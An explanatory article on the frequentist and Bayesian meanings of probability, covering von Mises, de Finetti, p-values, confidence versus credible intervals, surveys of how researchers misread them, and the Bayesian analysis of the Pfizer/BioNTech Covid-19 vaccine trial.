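# Bayesian and Frequentist Interpretations of Probability: Equal Numbers, Different Meanings

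## What do frequentists and Bayesians mean by probability?

Mathematicians have largely agreed on the rules of probability since the 1930s, but people still disagree about what the numbers mean. Frequentists interpret a probability as the share of cases in which something happens over a long run of repetitions, while Bayesians interpret it as a degree of belief. In many standard problems both reach the same number by different methods, and someone who sees only the number cannot tell which meaning is intended.

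Suppose a doctor says that a man about to have an operation has a 95% probability of surviving. On the frequency reading, she is saying that about 95 in 100 patients who have this operation survive it, and her claim is about this man only as a member of that group. On the belief reading, she is describing her own confidence that he will survive. She would consider 95 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if he does. One claim can be true without the other. For example, the doctor may know that 95% of such patients survive but be less confident about this man after examining him.

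The axioms of probability do not settle which claim she is making. Andrey Kolmogorov, the Russian mathematician who published the standard set in 1933, needed only three for the elementary theory: no probability is negative, the probability that some outcome occurs is 1, and the probability that one of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. It follows that if the probability of survival is 95%, the probability of death is 5%, but the axioms do not tell us where the 95% came from. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, they leave the starting numbers open, apart from the 1 for the certain event and the 0 for the impossible one. The axioms also describe quantities that have nothing to do with uncertainty. For example, if a metre rule is cut into pieces, the pieces' shares of its length obey all three.

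### Probability as frequency

John Venn, the English logician known for his diagrams, held the simplest frequency view. Writing in 1876 about the proportion of boys and girls among births, he concluded that the probability is simply the proportion. This lets us find probabilities by counting, but it makes them depend too much on what happens to have occurred. On this view, if someone tosses a coin once and then melts it down, its probability of heads was either 0 or 1. Any coin tossed an odd number of times in total is biased, because heads cannot make up exactly half of the tosses. The view also rules out a fair coin landing heads in nine of its only ten tosses, though fair coins sometimes do that.

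In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics*, a 1940 lecture, Richard von Mises replaced the tally with a limit. He defined the probability of a result as its limiting frequency within a kollektiv, an endless sequence of results that meets two conditions. First, the frequency of each result must approach a fixed value as the sequence goes on. Second, that value must stay the same in any subsequence picked out by a rule that uses only earlier results, which means that no gambling system works. The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on has a limiting frequency of one half, but it is not a kollektiv because a gambler who bets on 1 after every 0 always wins.

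Nobody has ever seen an endless sequence. Von Mises replied that nobody has seen an infinite straight line either, yet geometry uses them successfully. The analogy is imperfect because a short segment determines the whole line, whereas a finite run of tosses is compatible with any limit. Real coins also wear out, so the probability of heads has to be defined as the frequency that *would* appear if the tosses never stopped. Frequentism began with counts of actual births but now rests on hypothetical long runs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that there is always a fact about how those would turn out.

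Single cases are even harder to handle. Von Mises refused to apply his theory to the probability that Napoleon was a historical person and not a solar myth, because the question concerns an isolated fact that belongs to no series of observations. He also insisted that an individual has no probability of death. He did not consider this a defect, since physicists keep their exact definition of energy even though people use the word loosely. But his rule excludes more than he suggested, because he defined probability only for infinite sequences, and even a million people are a finite group.

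A frequentist can still bet on one-off events. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* uses the example of the 2016 American presidential election. In the summer before it, prediction markets put Hillary Clinton's chance of winning at about 75%. The more sensible frequentist the article describes would happily accept a bet on her at generous odds, but would deny that the bet rests on rigorous knowledge and would want it kept out of scientific journals.

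Even when there are plenty of cases, someone has to choose which ones to count. The patient is a man over 70 who smokes and has a particular surgeon. Suppose that 95% of all patients survive the operation, but 88% of those over 70 and 97% of this surgeon's patients do. Which of these is his probability of surviving? Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Narrowing the class does not solve it, because a class that fits him perfectly contains only him, so its frequency will be 0 or 1. Von Mises accepted that one event can belong to several kollektivs and have a different probability in each. This is consistent, but it doesn't tell the patient which probability to use when deciding whether to have the operation.

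Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not avoid this problem, because a doctor must still choose which survival rates to base her confidence on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes this point against a proposal to read medical probabilities as beliefs about individual patients. He argues that the doctor would still face the real problem of deciding which objective considerations should guide her judgment. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that when someone makes predictions for very many people at once, statistical tools can keep the problem small overall, although they cannot solve it for any one person.

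### Probability as degree of belief

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti developed the modern interpretation of probability as degree of belief at nearly the same time. Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 but died in 1930, aged 26, before it was published. According to the chapter *The subjective theory*, de Finetti, an Italian mathematician, said he had a complete exposition by April 1928, and he was the first to publish, in 1930.

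Both measured belief by betting. A person's credence, her degree of belief expressed as a probability, is the price at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if some event happens and nothing if it does not. The event need not be repeatable, so she can have a credence about Napoleon, about this patient, or about a coin that has already landed out of her sight. The coin shows the difference between the two readings most clearly. This particular toss has either come up heads or not, so there is no frequency left to assign to it, but an onlooker may still reasonably put her credence in heads at one half. In *Probabilism*, an essay first published in 1931, de Finetti (1989) held that the probability was never in the coin, and that whatever probability a person gives an event, no experience can prove her right or wrong.

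The best-known argument that beliefs should obey the same axioms as frequencies is the Dutch book argument. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person regards as individually fair but that together guarantee her a loss. In an example from de Finetti's essay, a numerologist is convinced that 7 and 39 will come up in the next lottery draw, and she puts their probabilities at 9/10 and 8/10. She must then give at least 7/10 to both coming up, because the probability that 7 fails to come up is only 1/10 and the probability that 39 fails to come up is only 2/10.

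Suppose she instead gives the pair a probability of 6/10. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on 7 for 0.90 and a ticket on 39 for 0.80, and buys a ticket on the pair from her for 0.60. She considers all three prices fair. She has paid 1.70 and received 0.60, so she starts 1.10 down.

| The draw | Her two tickets pay | She owes on the pair | Her final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both numbers come up | 2 | 1 | −0.10 |
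| Only one comes up | 1 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Neither comes up | 0 | 0 | −1.10 |

She loses whatever happens. At a price of 0.70 for the pair, the guaranteed loss disappears. The general theorem is that such a book can be made against anyone whose credences break the axioms. In the 1950s, the mathematician John Kemeny and others proved the converse, that nobody can make such a book against a person whose credences obey the axioms. Bayesians call such credences coherent.

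Critics mostly attack the step that equates belief with a betting price. People may refuse to bet, or ask more as sellers than they would pay as buyers, and a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. The argument holds up reasonably well against these objections if we read it as a test of consistency. Ramsey said that a person who broke the rules of probability would choose differently depending on how the options were presented, which is absurd whether or not any money changes hands.

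Consistency is a weak requirement, however. A numerologist who prices the pair at 0.70 meets it, and so does someone who thinks all the numbers equally likely. De Finetti accepted this. He called the numerologist crazy, but compared her to a person who finds castor oil the most delicious drink in the world, a taste that may horrify others but is not an error. The comparison is harder to accept in science, where two researchers can both be coherent, start with different priors (their probabilities before seeing the data), and draw different conclusions from the same experiment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* describes this as an inevitable subjective component in Bayesian inference.

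### Subjective and objective Bayesians

Bayesians disagree about how much freedom a person has in choosing a prior. Subjective Bayesians who follow de Finetti require only coherence and a fixed rule for updating on new evidence. De Finetti opened his 1974 treatise with the words "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". The passage, reprinted in Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, likens belief in objective probability to belief in phlogiston, fairies and witches.

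Objective Bayesians think that the evidence largely determines what a rational person should believe, and the strictest of them think it determines a single number. Harold Jeffreys, a Cambridge geophysicist, treated probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, a relation closer to logic than to psychology. Like de Finetti, he rejected frequency definitions, and he remarked in 1961 that students followed his system easily unless they had spent years persuading themselves that they understood the frequency theories. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes held that a probability expresses a state of knowledge and that people with the same knowledge must assign the same probabilities. Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, describes Jaynes's view as a form of epistemic objectivity and warns against confusing it with de Finetti's.

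Jaynes proposed turning knowledge into probabilities by choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows. He measured spread by entropy, the sum of −*p* log *p* over the possible outcomes. With natural logarithms, a 50–50 split between heads and tails has an entropy of 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so a person who knows nothing that favours either side should choose 50–50. With a finite list of outcomes and no other information, his method gives the same result as the older rule of assigning each outcome equal probability.

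Spreading probability evenly to represent ignorance can give conflicting answers for continuous quantities. If a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot, an even spread over lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a cube's side is at most half a foot. Such a cube has faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so an even spread over areas gives 1/4, and an even spread over volumes gives 1/8. Someone who knows nothing more about the cubes has no reason to choose one of these over the others. Jaynes proposed looking for an assignment that stays the same under every restatement of the problem that leaves the knowledge unchanged. Sometimes exactly one exists, which is real progress, but this is not guaranteed.

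### Bayes' theorem on either reading

An interpretation of probability is an account of what the number means, while a method of inference is a procedure for drawing conclusions from data. Each interpretation is usually paired with a particular method, but a person can accept one without the other. Bayes' theorem, the core of Bayesian method, follows from the axioms of probability, so frequentists accept it too. Von Mises used it in his lecture, illustrating it with urns.

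A room is full of urns. A quarter of them are "rich" urns, in which 80% of the balls are white, and the rest are "poor" urns, in which 40% are white. Someone picks an urn at random, draws one ball, and finds that it is white. What is the probability that the urn is rich?

The share of white balls in the chosen urn is the *parameter*, the fixed unknown quantity that the analysis tries to learn. The *prior* is the probability distribution it has before anyone sees the data, here 0.25 for rich and 0.75 for poor. The *likelihood* is the probability of the observed data, viewed as a function of the parameter: 0.8 if the urn is rich and 0.4 if it is poor. (These add up to 1.2, which is no mistake, since a likelihood is not a probability distribution over the parameter.) Bayes' theorem combines the two into the *posterior*, the distribution of the parameter after the update:

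P(parameter | data) = P(parameter) × P(data | parameter) / P(data)

Multiplying the prior probability of each type of urn by its chance of yielding a white ball gives 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for a rich urn and 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 for a poor one. These add up to 0.50, the overall probability of a white ball, so the posterior probability that the urn is rich is 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. If the person puts the ball back and draws white again, 40% becomes the new prior, and the same calculation raises the probability to 57%.

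Von Mises could read every number here as a frequency. In 1,000 repetitions, about 250 of the urns are rich and yield 200 white balls, while 750 are poor and yield 300, so 200 of the 500 white balls, or 40%, come from rich urns. De Finetti could reach the same 40% for a single urn, with no repetitions, if his credence that it was rich began at 25%. Someone else who began at 75% would reach 86% after seeing the same white ball. The difference comes from their priors, since a white ball is twice as probable from a rich urn as from a poor one and so doubles the odds for both, from 1:3 to 2:3 for him and from 3:1 to 6:1 for her.

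Counting could settle the prior if there were a room of urns to count, but scientific problems seldom come with one. A vaccine, for example, has one true efficacy, and nobody drew it at random from a stock of vaccines with known proportions. A hypothesis about that efficacy is either true or false, so under the frequency interpretation it has no probability to update. Von Mises resisted this last step. He conceded that the prior is unknown or nearly so in most practical problems, but he insisted that estimation always presupposes a population of urns, and he rejected the common statement that the parameter is simply a constant. Frequentists who do treat it as a constant assign probabilities to the data and the procedure instead, which leads them to p-values and confidence intervals.

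## What do a p-value, a confidence interval and a credible interval each claim?

In a survey of 1,502 American adults, 75% said they had read a book in the past year. *Comparing Bayesian and frequentist interval estimates*, part of an online statistics textbook, uses this result to draw three kinds of conclusion about all American adults. A p-value of 0.000012 counts against the hypothesis that the true share of readers is only 70%. A 98% confidence interval for the share runs from 72.4% to 77.6%, and a 98% credible interval runs from 71.8% to 77.1%. The intervals are nearly the same, but 98% confidence is a claim about the method that produced the interval, while 98% credibility is a claim about the share of readers itself.

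### P-values and type I error rates

A *p-value* is the probability, if the tested hypothesis is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. Suppose that T measures how far the data depart from the hypothesis H₀, and that t is the value of T in the actual data. Then, reading the vertical bar as "given",

p = P(T ≥ t | H₀)

In the survey, H₀ is that 70% of adults had read a book. If that were true, only about one random sample in 100,000 would contain 75% or more readers. So either something very rare has happened or H₀ is false. The calculation assumes H₀, so it cannot give the probability that H₀ is true. It also includes samples with 76% or 80% readers, which nobody observed.

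The British biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher popularized the p-value as an index of evidence in his 1925 book for research workers, according to The Conversation's *Give p a chance*, though he did not invent it. To Fisher, a smaller p-value meant stronger evidence against the null hypothesis, which is the hypothesis under test and usually states that there is no effect.

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for good decision rules instead. On their approach, a researcher decides before seeing the data which results will make her reject the null hypothesis. She chooses them so that

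α = P(reject H₀ | H₀)

is small, often 5%. This α is the *type I error rate*, or how often a test rejects a true null hypothesis in repeated use. Among rules with the same α, the most efficient is the one that most often rejects the null hypothesis when a rival hypothesis is true.

P-values and error rates are easy to confuse, because "reject when p is at most 0.05" is a rule with a type I error rate of 5%. Suppose two laboratories use this rule, and one gets a p-value of 0.04 while the other gets 0.0001. Fisher would say that the second has much stronger evidence against the null hypothesis. Under the Neyman–Pearson approach, both reject it, using a rule that wrongly rejects 5% of true null hypotheses. The second laboratory cannot claim an error rate of 0.01%, because it would also have rejected at a p-value of 0.04. Hubbard, Bayarri and colleagues (2003) discuss this distinction in *Confusion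 over Measures of Evidence (p's) versus Errors (α's)*.

In most journals, authors now mix the two approaches by reporting a p-value and calling the result "statistically significant" if p is below a preset α. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) say in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* that this mixture has led many people to misread p-values as error probabilities.

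### Neyman's confidence intervals

Jerzy Neyman applied the same long-run thinking to estimation. The *coverage* of an interval procedure is the share of repeated experiments in which it captures the true parameter. A *confidence interval* is an interval from a procedure with a stated coverage, whatever the true parameter is. If θ is the parameter, and L(X) and U(X) are the lower and upper limits calculated from data X, a 95% procedure satisfies

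P(L(X) ≤ θ ≤ U(X) | θ) = 0.95 for every θ

The data vary from one experiment to the next, so the limits vary too, but θ is fixed. Because the equation holds for every θ, a researcher can rely on it without knowing θ or giving it a prior.

Neyman (1937), in *Outline of a Theory of Statistical Estimation*, avoided priors because they are usually unknown, as von Mises also conceded, and because he treated most parameters as constants. He pointed out that not knowing the 1,000th decimal of π did not make it random. Similarly, the average income of Londoners in 1935 either was between £100 and £300 or was not, so the probability that it fell in that range is 1 or 0.

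Neyman knew that Harold Jeffreys's theory would allow a fractional probability here, based on earlier economic knowledge. He thought that rival theories of probability could be equally legitimate, as Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry are. Jeffreys communicated Neyman's paper to the Royal Society.

Neyman told the practical statistician to make the observations, calculate the two limits, and then state that the parameter lies between them. If the procedure has 99% coverage, about 99% of such statements will be correct in the long run, even if the statistician works on a thousand different problems and never repeats an experiment.

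But suppose the data give limits of 1 and 2. Is there now a 99% probability that the parameter lies between them? Neyman wrote that the answer is "obviously in the negative", because nothing random is left. He compared the statistician to the bank in a casino, which wins a known share of future games however the gamblers bet. Learning that the roulette ball has stopped at number 1 does not help the bank's owner guess where they placed their bets. Similarly, the statistician cannot tell the parameter's value from the data alone.

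Neyman wrote in 1941 that we decide to behave as if the parameter were inside the confidence interval, and that this doesn't involve believing it is (quoted in Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015, *Continued misinterpretation of confidence intervals*). Many people find this view too austere, and whether high coverage can justify belief in a particular interval is still disputed.

### Credible intervals

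A *credible interval* is an interval that holds a stated share of the posterior probability. For a 95% interval from a to b, and observed data x,

P(a ≤ θ ≤ b | x) = 0.95

For a credible interval, the data and the limits are fixed, and the probability describes uncertainty about θ. In the survey of readers, a Bayesian can say that the true share has a 98% probability of lying between 71.8% and 77.1%. She considers the share 49 times as likely to be inside the interval as outside it.

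To say this, she needs a prior. The Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine (CEBM) in Oxford shows the prior's effect with a woman whose blood pressure measures 145 and then 135. If one person's readings vary with a standard deviation of 6, the 95% confidence interval for her usual blood pressure is 131.7 to 148.3, centred on the readings' average of 140. If a doctor also knows that women of her age average 120, with a standard deviation of 12, using this as the prior gives a 95% credible interval of 129.9 to 145.6, which is slightly narrower and closer to 120. The shift is small because this prior has only a quarter of the weight of one reading.

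### Coverage in rows, posterior probability in columns

A small table can show both kinds of probability. Suppose a district has 1,000 wells, each with a nitrate level of 1, 2 or 3. A crude test strip turns yellow, green, blue or purple. The table shows how many wells of each level give each colour. The interval reported for each colour is in brackets after it, and bold marks the wells whose true level is in that interval.

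| True level | Yellow (1) | Green (1–2) | Blue (2–3) | Purple (3) | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **300** | **180** | 90 | 30 | 480 of 600 = 80% |
| 2 | 30 | **120** | **120** | 30 | 240 of 300 = 80% |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | **30** | **50** | 80 of 100 = 80% |
| Captured | 300 of 335 = 90% | 300 of 315 = 95% | 150 of 240 = 62.5% | 50 of 110 = 45% | 800 of 1,000 = 80% |

These are 80% confidence intervals, built by Neyman's method. For each level, Neyman would pick a set of colours that together turn up 80% of the time, such as yellow and green for level 1, green and blue for level 2, and blue and purple for level 3. The interval for a colour contains every level whose set includes that colour, so the interval for green is levels 1 and 2. Each interval leaves out exactly the levels that a test with a 20% type I error rate would reject.

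Coverage is a property of each row. Someone who tests the same well repeatedly stays in one row because the well's level never changes, and 80% of her intervals contain that level. This is true in every row, so she does not need to know which row she is in or how many wells are in the others.

Posterior probability is calculated separately for each column. Someone who tests a randomly chosen well once and sees a purple strip knows her column but not her row. Her confidence interval contains only level 3, but just 50 of the 110 wells that turn the strip purple have that level, so the interval's posterior probability is 45%. After a green strip, the interval 1–2 has a posterior probability of 95%. A Bayesian would also choose some intervals differently. After a blue strip, she would prefer 1–2, with a posterior probability of 87.5%, to the confidence interval 2–3, with only 62.5%.

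Over the whole table, the two must agree. Averaging the coverage over the rows, weighted by the prior, gives 80%. Averaging the posterior probabilities over the columns, weighted by how often each colour occurs, also gives 80%, because both calculations count the same 800 wells. In symbols, where C(x) is the interval reported for data x,

Σ P(θ) × P(θ in C(X) | θ) = Σ P(x) × P(θ in C(x) | x)

with the left-hand sum running over parameter values and the right-hand sum over possible data. This holds for any interval procedure and any prior that adds up to 1. It means that a Bayesian cannot consistently think that a procedure with 80% coverage is overconfident whatever the data, although she can think so about a particular colour.

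How far the columns are from 80% depends on the prior. If the three levels were equally common, every row would still show 80%, but the posterior probabilities would be 77% after yellow or purple and 82% after green or blue. The confidence intervals would then also be close to 80% credible intervals.

### Swapping the two probabilities

The same table shows why P(data | hypothesis) is not P(hypothesis | data). Suppose the null hypothesis is that a well has level 1, and purple is the most extreme colour. Of the 600 wells with level 1, 30 turn the strip purple, so a purple strip gives a p-value of 30/600, or 0.05. In total, 110 wells turn the strip purple, and 30 of them have level 1, so the probability that a well with a purple strip has level 1 is 30/110, or 27%, not 5%.

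People can make the same mistake with Type I error rates. An inspector who rejects level 1 whenever the strip turns purple will wrongly reject it for 5% of the wells that have that level, but 27% of her rejections will be wrong. If 900 of the 1,000 wells had level 1, 80 had level 2 and 20 had level 3, the strip would turn purple for 45, 8 and 10 of them. The p-value would still be 0.05, but the probability that a well with a purple strip has level 1 would be 45/63, or 71%. Calculating this probability from the p-value requires the prior, although in some problems particular priors make the two equal.

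Reading a 95% confidence interval as having a 95% probability of containing the parameter is the same swap, because it applies a figure from the rows to a column.

### How often do researchers make these mistakes?

Hoekstra, Morey and colleagues gave a questionnaire to 442 first-year psychology students, 34 master's students and 120 researchers at Dutch universities (*Robust misinterpretation of confidence intervals*, 2014). It described a professor who reports a 95% confidence interval of 0.1 to 0.4 for a mean, and asked which of six statements follow. Hoekstra and colleagues considered all six false. The table shows shortened versions of the statements and the share of each group that accepted each one.

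| Statement | First-year students | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is above 0 with at least 95% probability | 51% | 38% |
| The mean is exactly 0 with less than 5% probability | 55% | 47% |
| The null hypothesis of a zero mean is likely to be wrong | 73% | 86% |
| The mean is between 0.1 and 0.4 with 95% probability | 58% | 59% |
| We can be 95% confident that it is between 0.1 and 0.4 | 49% | 55% |
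| In 95% of repetitions, the true mean would be between 0.1 and 0.4 | 66% | 58% |

The last statement wrongly treats the true mean as changing between repetitions, though it sounds like the correct definition. The mean stays the same while the interval changes, and 95% of those intervals would contain the mean. On average, researchers accepted 3.45 of the six statements, about as many as first-year students who had not yet studied statistical inference (3.51). Only 3% of the researchers rejected all six, and people who rated themselves as more experienced did no better.

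García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2016), in *The Interpretation of Scholars' Interpretations of Confidence Intervals*, objected that the questionnaire contained no true statements and did not allow "I don't know", so guesses counted as misunderstandings. They repeated it with 313 first-year and 158 master's students in Madrid, adding two statements that they considered correct. The first-year students accepted the original and added statements equally often, as one would expect from guessing. The master's students were more likely to accept the added statements, and the difference grew when the researchers removed answers that the students would have preferred to leave blank. But one of the added statements gives a 0.95 probability that the mean lies between 0.1 and 0.4, which Neyman would also have rejected.

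Miller and Ulrich (2016), in *Interpreting confidence intervals*, also objected that respondents may have had a different but legitimate meaning of "probability" in mind. Morey and colleagues replied that the answers do not fit any meaning of the word. If there is a 95% probability that the mean is between 0.1 and 0.4, there must be at least a 95% probability that it is above 0. Yet of the respondents beyond first year who accepted the first statement, only 51% accepted the second.

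This reply is convincing evidence that many respondents were confused. But some may have guessed, so the survey doesn't measure how many researchers firmly believe each false statement.

Even statisticians seem to misinterpret p-values. Lytsy, Hartman and Pingel (2022), in *Misinterpretations of P-values and statistical tests persists among researchers and professionals*, asked 64 members of Swedish statistical and epidemiological societies and 75 doctoral students what a significant p-value of 0.024 shows. Only 12.5% of the society members and 10.7% of the students chose the intended answer, that it neither proves either hypothesis nor shows that either is probable or improbable. Among the society members, 73% said it shows that the null hypothesis is improbable. The survey may have exaggerated the problem because it didn't offer the answer that the result makes the null hypothesis *less*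 probable than before, which is often true.

The 2026 review by Lytsy and colleagues covers 55 studies published between 1963 and 2024, with more than 15,000 participants. The studies differ too much to give one overall error rate, but the reviewers found widespread misunderstanding in every group, including people with long statistical training. In one Chinese survey of 1,479 researchers and students, more than 90% accepted at least one false statement about a confidence interval. Some survey writers also made mistakes. In one questionnaire, they gave the type I error rate as the correct definition of a p-value, and in another, they marked respondents right for saying the true value had a 95% likelihood of being inside the interval.

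Hoekstra and colleagues argue that mistaking a confidence interval for a credible interval is not harmless even when the two have the same limits, partly because anyone who does so skips the step of choosing a prior. In the example of the wells, the choice of prior determines whether a purple strip means a 77% or a 45% probability of level 3.

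## How did one vaccine trial give nearly the same interval both ways?

In the wells example, the prior came from counting all 1,000 wells. Nobody could do that for BNT162b2, the Covid-19 vaccine that Pfizer and BioNTech tested in a large trial in 2020. Their statisticians chose a weak prior instead and calculated a 95% credible interval of 90.3% to 97.6% for the vaccine's efficacy. A standard 95% confidence interval for the same data, which uses no prior, runs from 90.0% to 97.9%.

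The researchers randomly assigned 43,548 people to receive two doses of either the vaccine or a placebo. Their main analysis counted cases of Covid-19 that began at least a week after the second dose among the 36,523 participants with no sign of earlier infection. There were 8 cases in the vaccine group and 162 in the placebo group. *The design and analysis of vaccine trials for COVID-19* (Senn, 2022) covers this trial and four other large ones. The other four all used frequentist analyses.

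### From 170 cases to a credible interval

Vaccine efficacy (VE) is the proportion by which a vaccine cuts the rate of disease:

VE = 1 − (rate in the vaccine group) / (rate in the placebo group)

The researchers followed the vaccine group for 2,214 person-years and the placebo group for 2,222. That gives 3.6 cases per 1,000 person-years with the vaccine and 72.9 with the placebo, so the observed efficacy is 95.0%.

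To get an interval, the statisticians looked only at the people who fell ill and asked what share of them had received the vaccine. Call the true share θ. If both groups have the same follow-up, then for every case in the placebo group there will be, on average, 1 − VE cases in the vaccine group. Together that makes 2 − VE cases, so

θ = (1 − VE) / (2 − VE)

A useless vaccine has a θ of 1/2, because cases fall equally in both groups. An efficacy of 30% gives a θ of 0.41, and 95% gives 0.048. In the trial, 8 of the 170 cases were in the vaccinated group, a share of 0.047. Working with θ also means the statisticians don't have to model how common Covid-19 was during the trial.

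The trial's plan, *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan* (2020), gives θ a Beta(0.700102, 1) prior. A Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution covers the values from 0 to 1, with a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and a density proportional to θ^(*a*−1) × (1−θ)^(*b*−1). The mean of this prior is 0.4118, which corresponds to an efficacy of 30%, but the prior is very vague. Its central 95% runs from an efficacy of 99.5% down to about −2,600%, at which the vaccine would make Covid-19 about 27 times as common.

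If each case independently has a probability θ of being in the vaccine group, the likelihood of 8 vaccine cases and 162 placebo cases is proportional to θ⁸ × (1−θ)¹⁶². Multiplying by the prior gives

θ^(−0.299898) × θ⁸ × (1−θ)¹⁶² = θ^7.700102 × (1−θ)¹⁶²

This has the shape of a Beta(8.700102, 163) density, so that is the posterior. Updating adds the 8 vaccine cases to the prior's first parameter and the 162 placebo cases to its second.

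The central 95% of this posterior runs from a θ of about 0.023 to about 0.088. The last step is to turn these limits back into efficacies, allowing for the slightly different follow-up times:

VE = 1 − θ/(1−θ) × 2,222/2,214

The larger θ gives the lower limit for efficacy, 90.3%, and the smaller θ gives the upper limit, 97.6%. In *On Some Modeling Issues in Estimating Vaccine Efficacy*, Gasparini (2024) sets out this calculation, which reproduces the published interval.

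### The confidence interval for the same cases

The Clopper–Pearson confidence interval excludes values of θ that would make the observed count surprising. If the true efficacy were 90.0%, about 15 of the 170 cases should be in the vaccine group, and the probability of seeing 8 or fewer would be 2.5%. If it were 97.9%, there should be only three or four, and the probability of seeing 8 or more would again be 2.5%. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 90.0% to 97.9%. Its limits on the θ scale are also percentiles of beta distributions, Beta(8, 163) and Beta(9, 162), both close to the posterior.

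A Bayesian who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the vaccine's efficacy is between 90.3% and 97.6%. A frequentist can say only that the interval from 90.0% to 97.9% came from a method whose intervals would contain the true efficacy in at least 95% of repeated trials.

She says "at least" because cases come in whole numbers, so the method's coverage cannot be exactly 95% at every efficacy and tends to be higher. Gasparini, Di Trani and Ratta (2026), in *New, Shorter Small-Sample Intervals for Vaccine Efficacy*, measured coverage by simulating 10,000 trials for each of 40 combinations of efficacy, trial size and recruitment pattern. Coverage ranged from 95.1% to 97.7% for the Clopper–Pearson intervals, and from 94.6% to 95.5% for credible intervals calculated with the same kind of prior as in the real trial. So in trials like this one, the Bayesian interval also comes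 very close to meeting the frequentist's standard, and it is usually a little narrower.

In the published article on the trial, one table correctly labeled 90.3% to 97.6% a credible interval, and another gave the Clopper–Pearson interval for the same 8 and 162 cases. But the main text called 90.3% to 97.6% a "95% confidence interval". Ji and Yuan (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the Bayesian Design and Analysis*, criticize this error and cite similar ones in other medical papers. They partly blame the shared abbreviation "CI" and suggest "BI" for Bayesian intervals. The error did not affect the decision about the vaccine, and a reader who compared only the numbers would probably not have noticed it.

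### Nine cases in Brazil

The difference is much easier to see in small subgroups. The table shows intervals that Gasparini and colleagues calculated from the published counts. They used the trial's prior for the credible intervals and the Clopper–Pearson method for the confidence intervals. The first row comes from a later follow-up of the same trial.

| Participants | Cases, vaccine : placebo | 95% credible interval for VE | 95% confidence interval for VE |
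|---|---|---|---|
| All, March 2021 | 77 : 850 | 89.0% to 93.1% | 89.0% to 93.2% |
| All, November 2020 | 8 : 162 | 90.3% to 97.6% | 90.0% to 97.9% |
| Men | 3 : 81 | 89.7% to 98.9% | 88.9% to 99.3% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 3 : 53 | 83.9% to 98.3% | 82.7% to 98.9% |
| Aged 65 and over | 1 : 19 | 71.7% to 99.2% | 66.7% to 99.9% |
| Brazil | 1 : 8 | 29.6% to 98.4% | 8.3% to 99.7% |

In Brazil, the Bayesian puts only a 2.5% probability on an efficacy below 29.6%, while the frequentist cannot rule out 10%. This could matter in practice. The American regulator's guidance in 2020 asked for a lower limit above 30%, which the Brazilian credible interval only just misses. (Nobody proposed to judge the vaccine on nine cases, and the researchers had not designed the trial to settle its efficacy in each country.)

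Part of the gap comes from the prior, which adds 0.7 to the vaccine cases and 1 to the placebo cases. This hardly matters when the counts are 8 and 162 but matters a lot when they are 1 and 8. With a flat prior on θ, Beta(1, 1), the lower limit for Brazil would be about 21% instead of 29.6%. The rest arises because the Clopper–Pearson method gives wider intervals than necessary, especially in small samples. Nine cases can split between two groups in only ten ways, so the method has few possible intervals, and they have to be wide.

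The choice of statistical model can also affect the interval. Both methods in the table treat the total number of cases and the follow-up times as fixed. Gasparini and colleagues argue that these carry some information about efficacy, since people who catch Covid-19 stop contributing follow-up time. Their Bayesian model uses this information and gives an interval of 38.1% to 98.5% for Brazil. For the whole trial in November 2020, it gives 90.4% to 97.6%, almost the same as the published interval.

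### A Bayesian threshold with a frequentist error rate

The statisticians also had to decide in advance what would count as success. They planned to look at the data up to five times and to declare the vaccine effective if the posterior probability of an efficacy above 30% exceeded 99.5% at any of the first four looks or 98.6% at the last.

The statisticians set these thresholds to control a frequentist error rate, although the thresholds look like statements about how sure the researchers wanted to be. Their null hypothesis was that the vaccine's efficacy was no more than 30%. They wanted the type I error rate, the chance of declaring success if the efficacy was exactly 30%, to be at most 2.5% over the whole trial. The table gives the plan's figures.

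| Total cases at the look | Posterior probability required | Most vaccine cases allowed | Chance of success at this look if VE is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 99.5% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 62 | 99.5% | 15 | 0.3% |
| 92 | 99.5% | 25 | 0.2% |
| 120 | 99.5% | 35 | 0.2% |
| 164 | 98.6% | 53 | 0.7% |

At the last look, 53 vaccine cases out of 164 would give a posterior probability of about 99.0%, which is enough for the trial to succeed, but a 54th would lower it to about 98.5%, which is too low. Each threshold on the posterior probability is therefore equivalent to a limit on the number of vaccine cases, and a frequentist can calculate how often a vaccine with 30% efficacy would meet it. According to the *Protocol C4591001 (PF-07302048) Statistical Analysis Plan*, the chance over all five looks is 2.1%. A vaccine with 60% efficacy would succeed 86.6% of the time.

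If the statisticians had planned only one look at the data, they could have required a posterior probability of about 97.5%, because with a weak prior this gives a type I error rate close to 2.5%. But each extra look is another chance to declare success by mistake, so they needed stricter thresholds. There is generally no simple formula for these. He and Yu (2026) explain in *adabay* that designers have to simulate many trials and adjust the thresholds until the error rate is acceptable.

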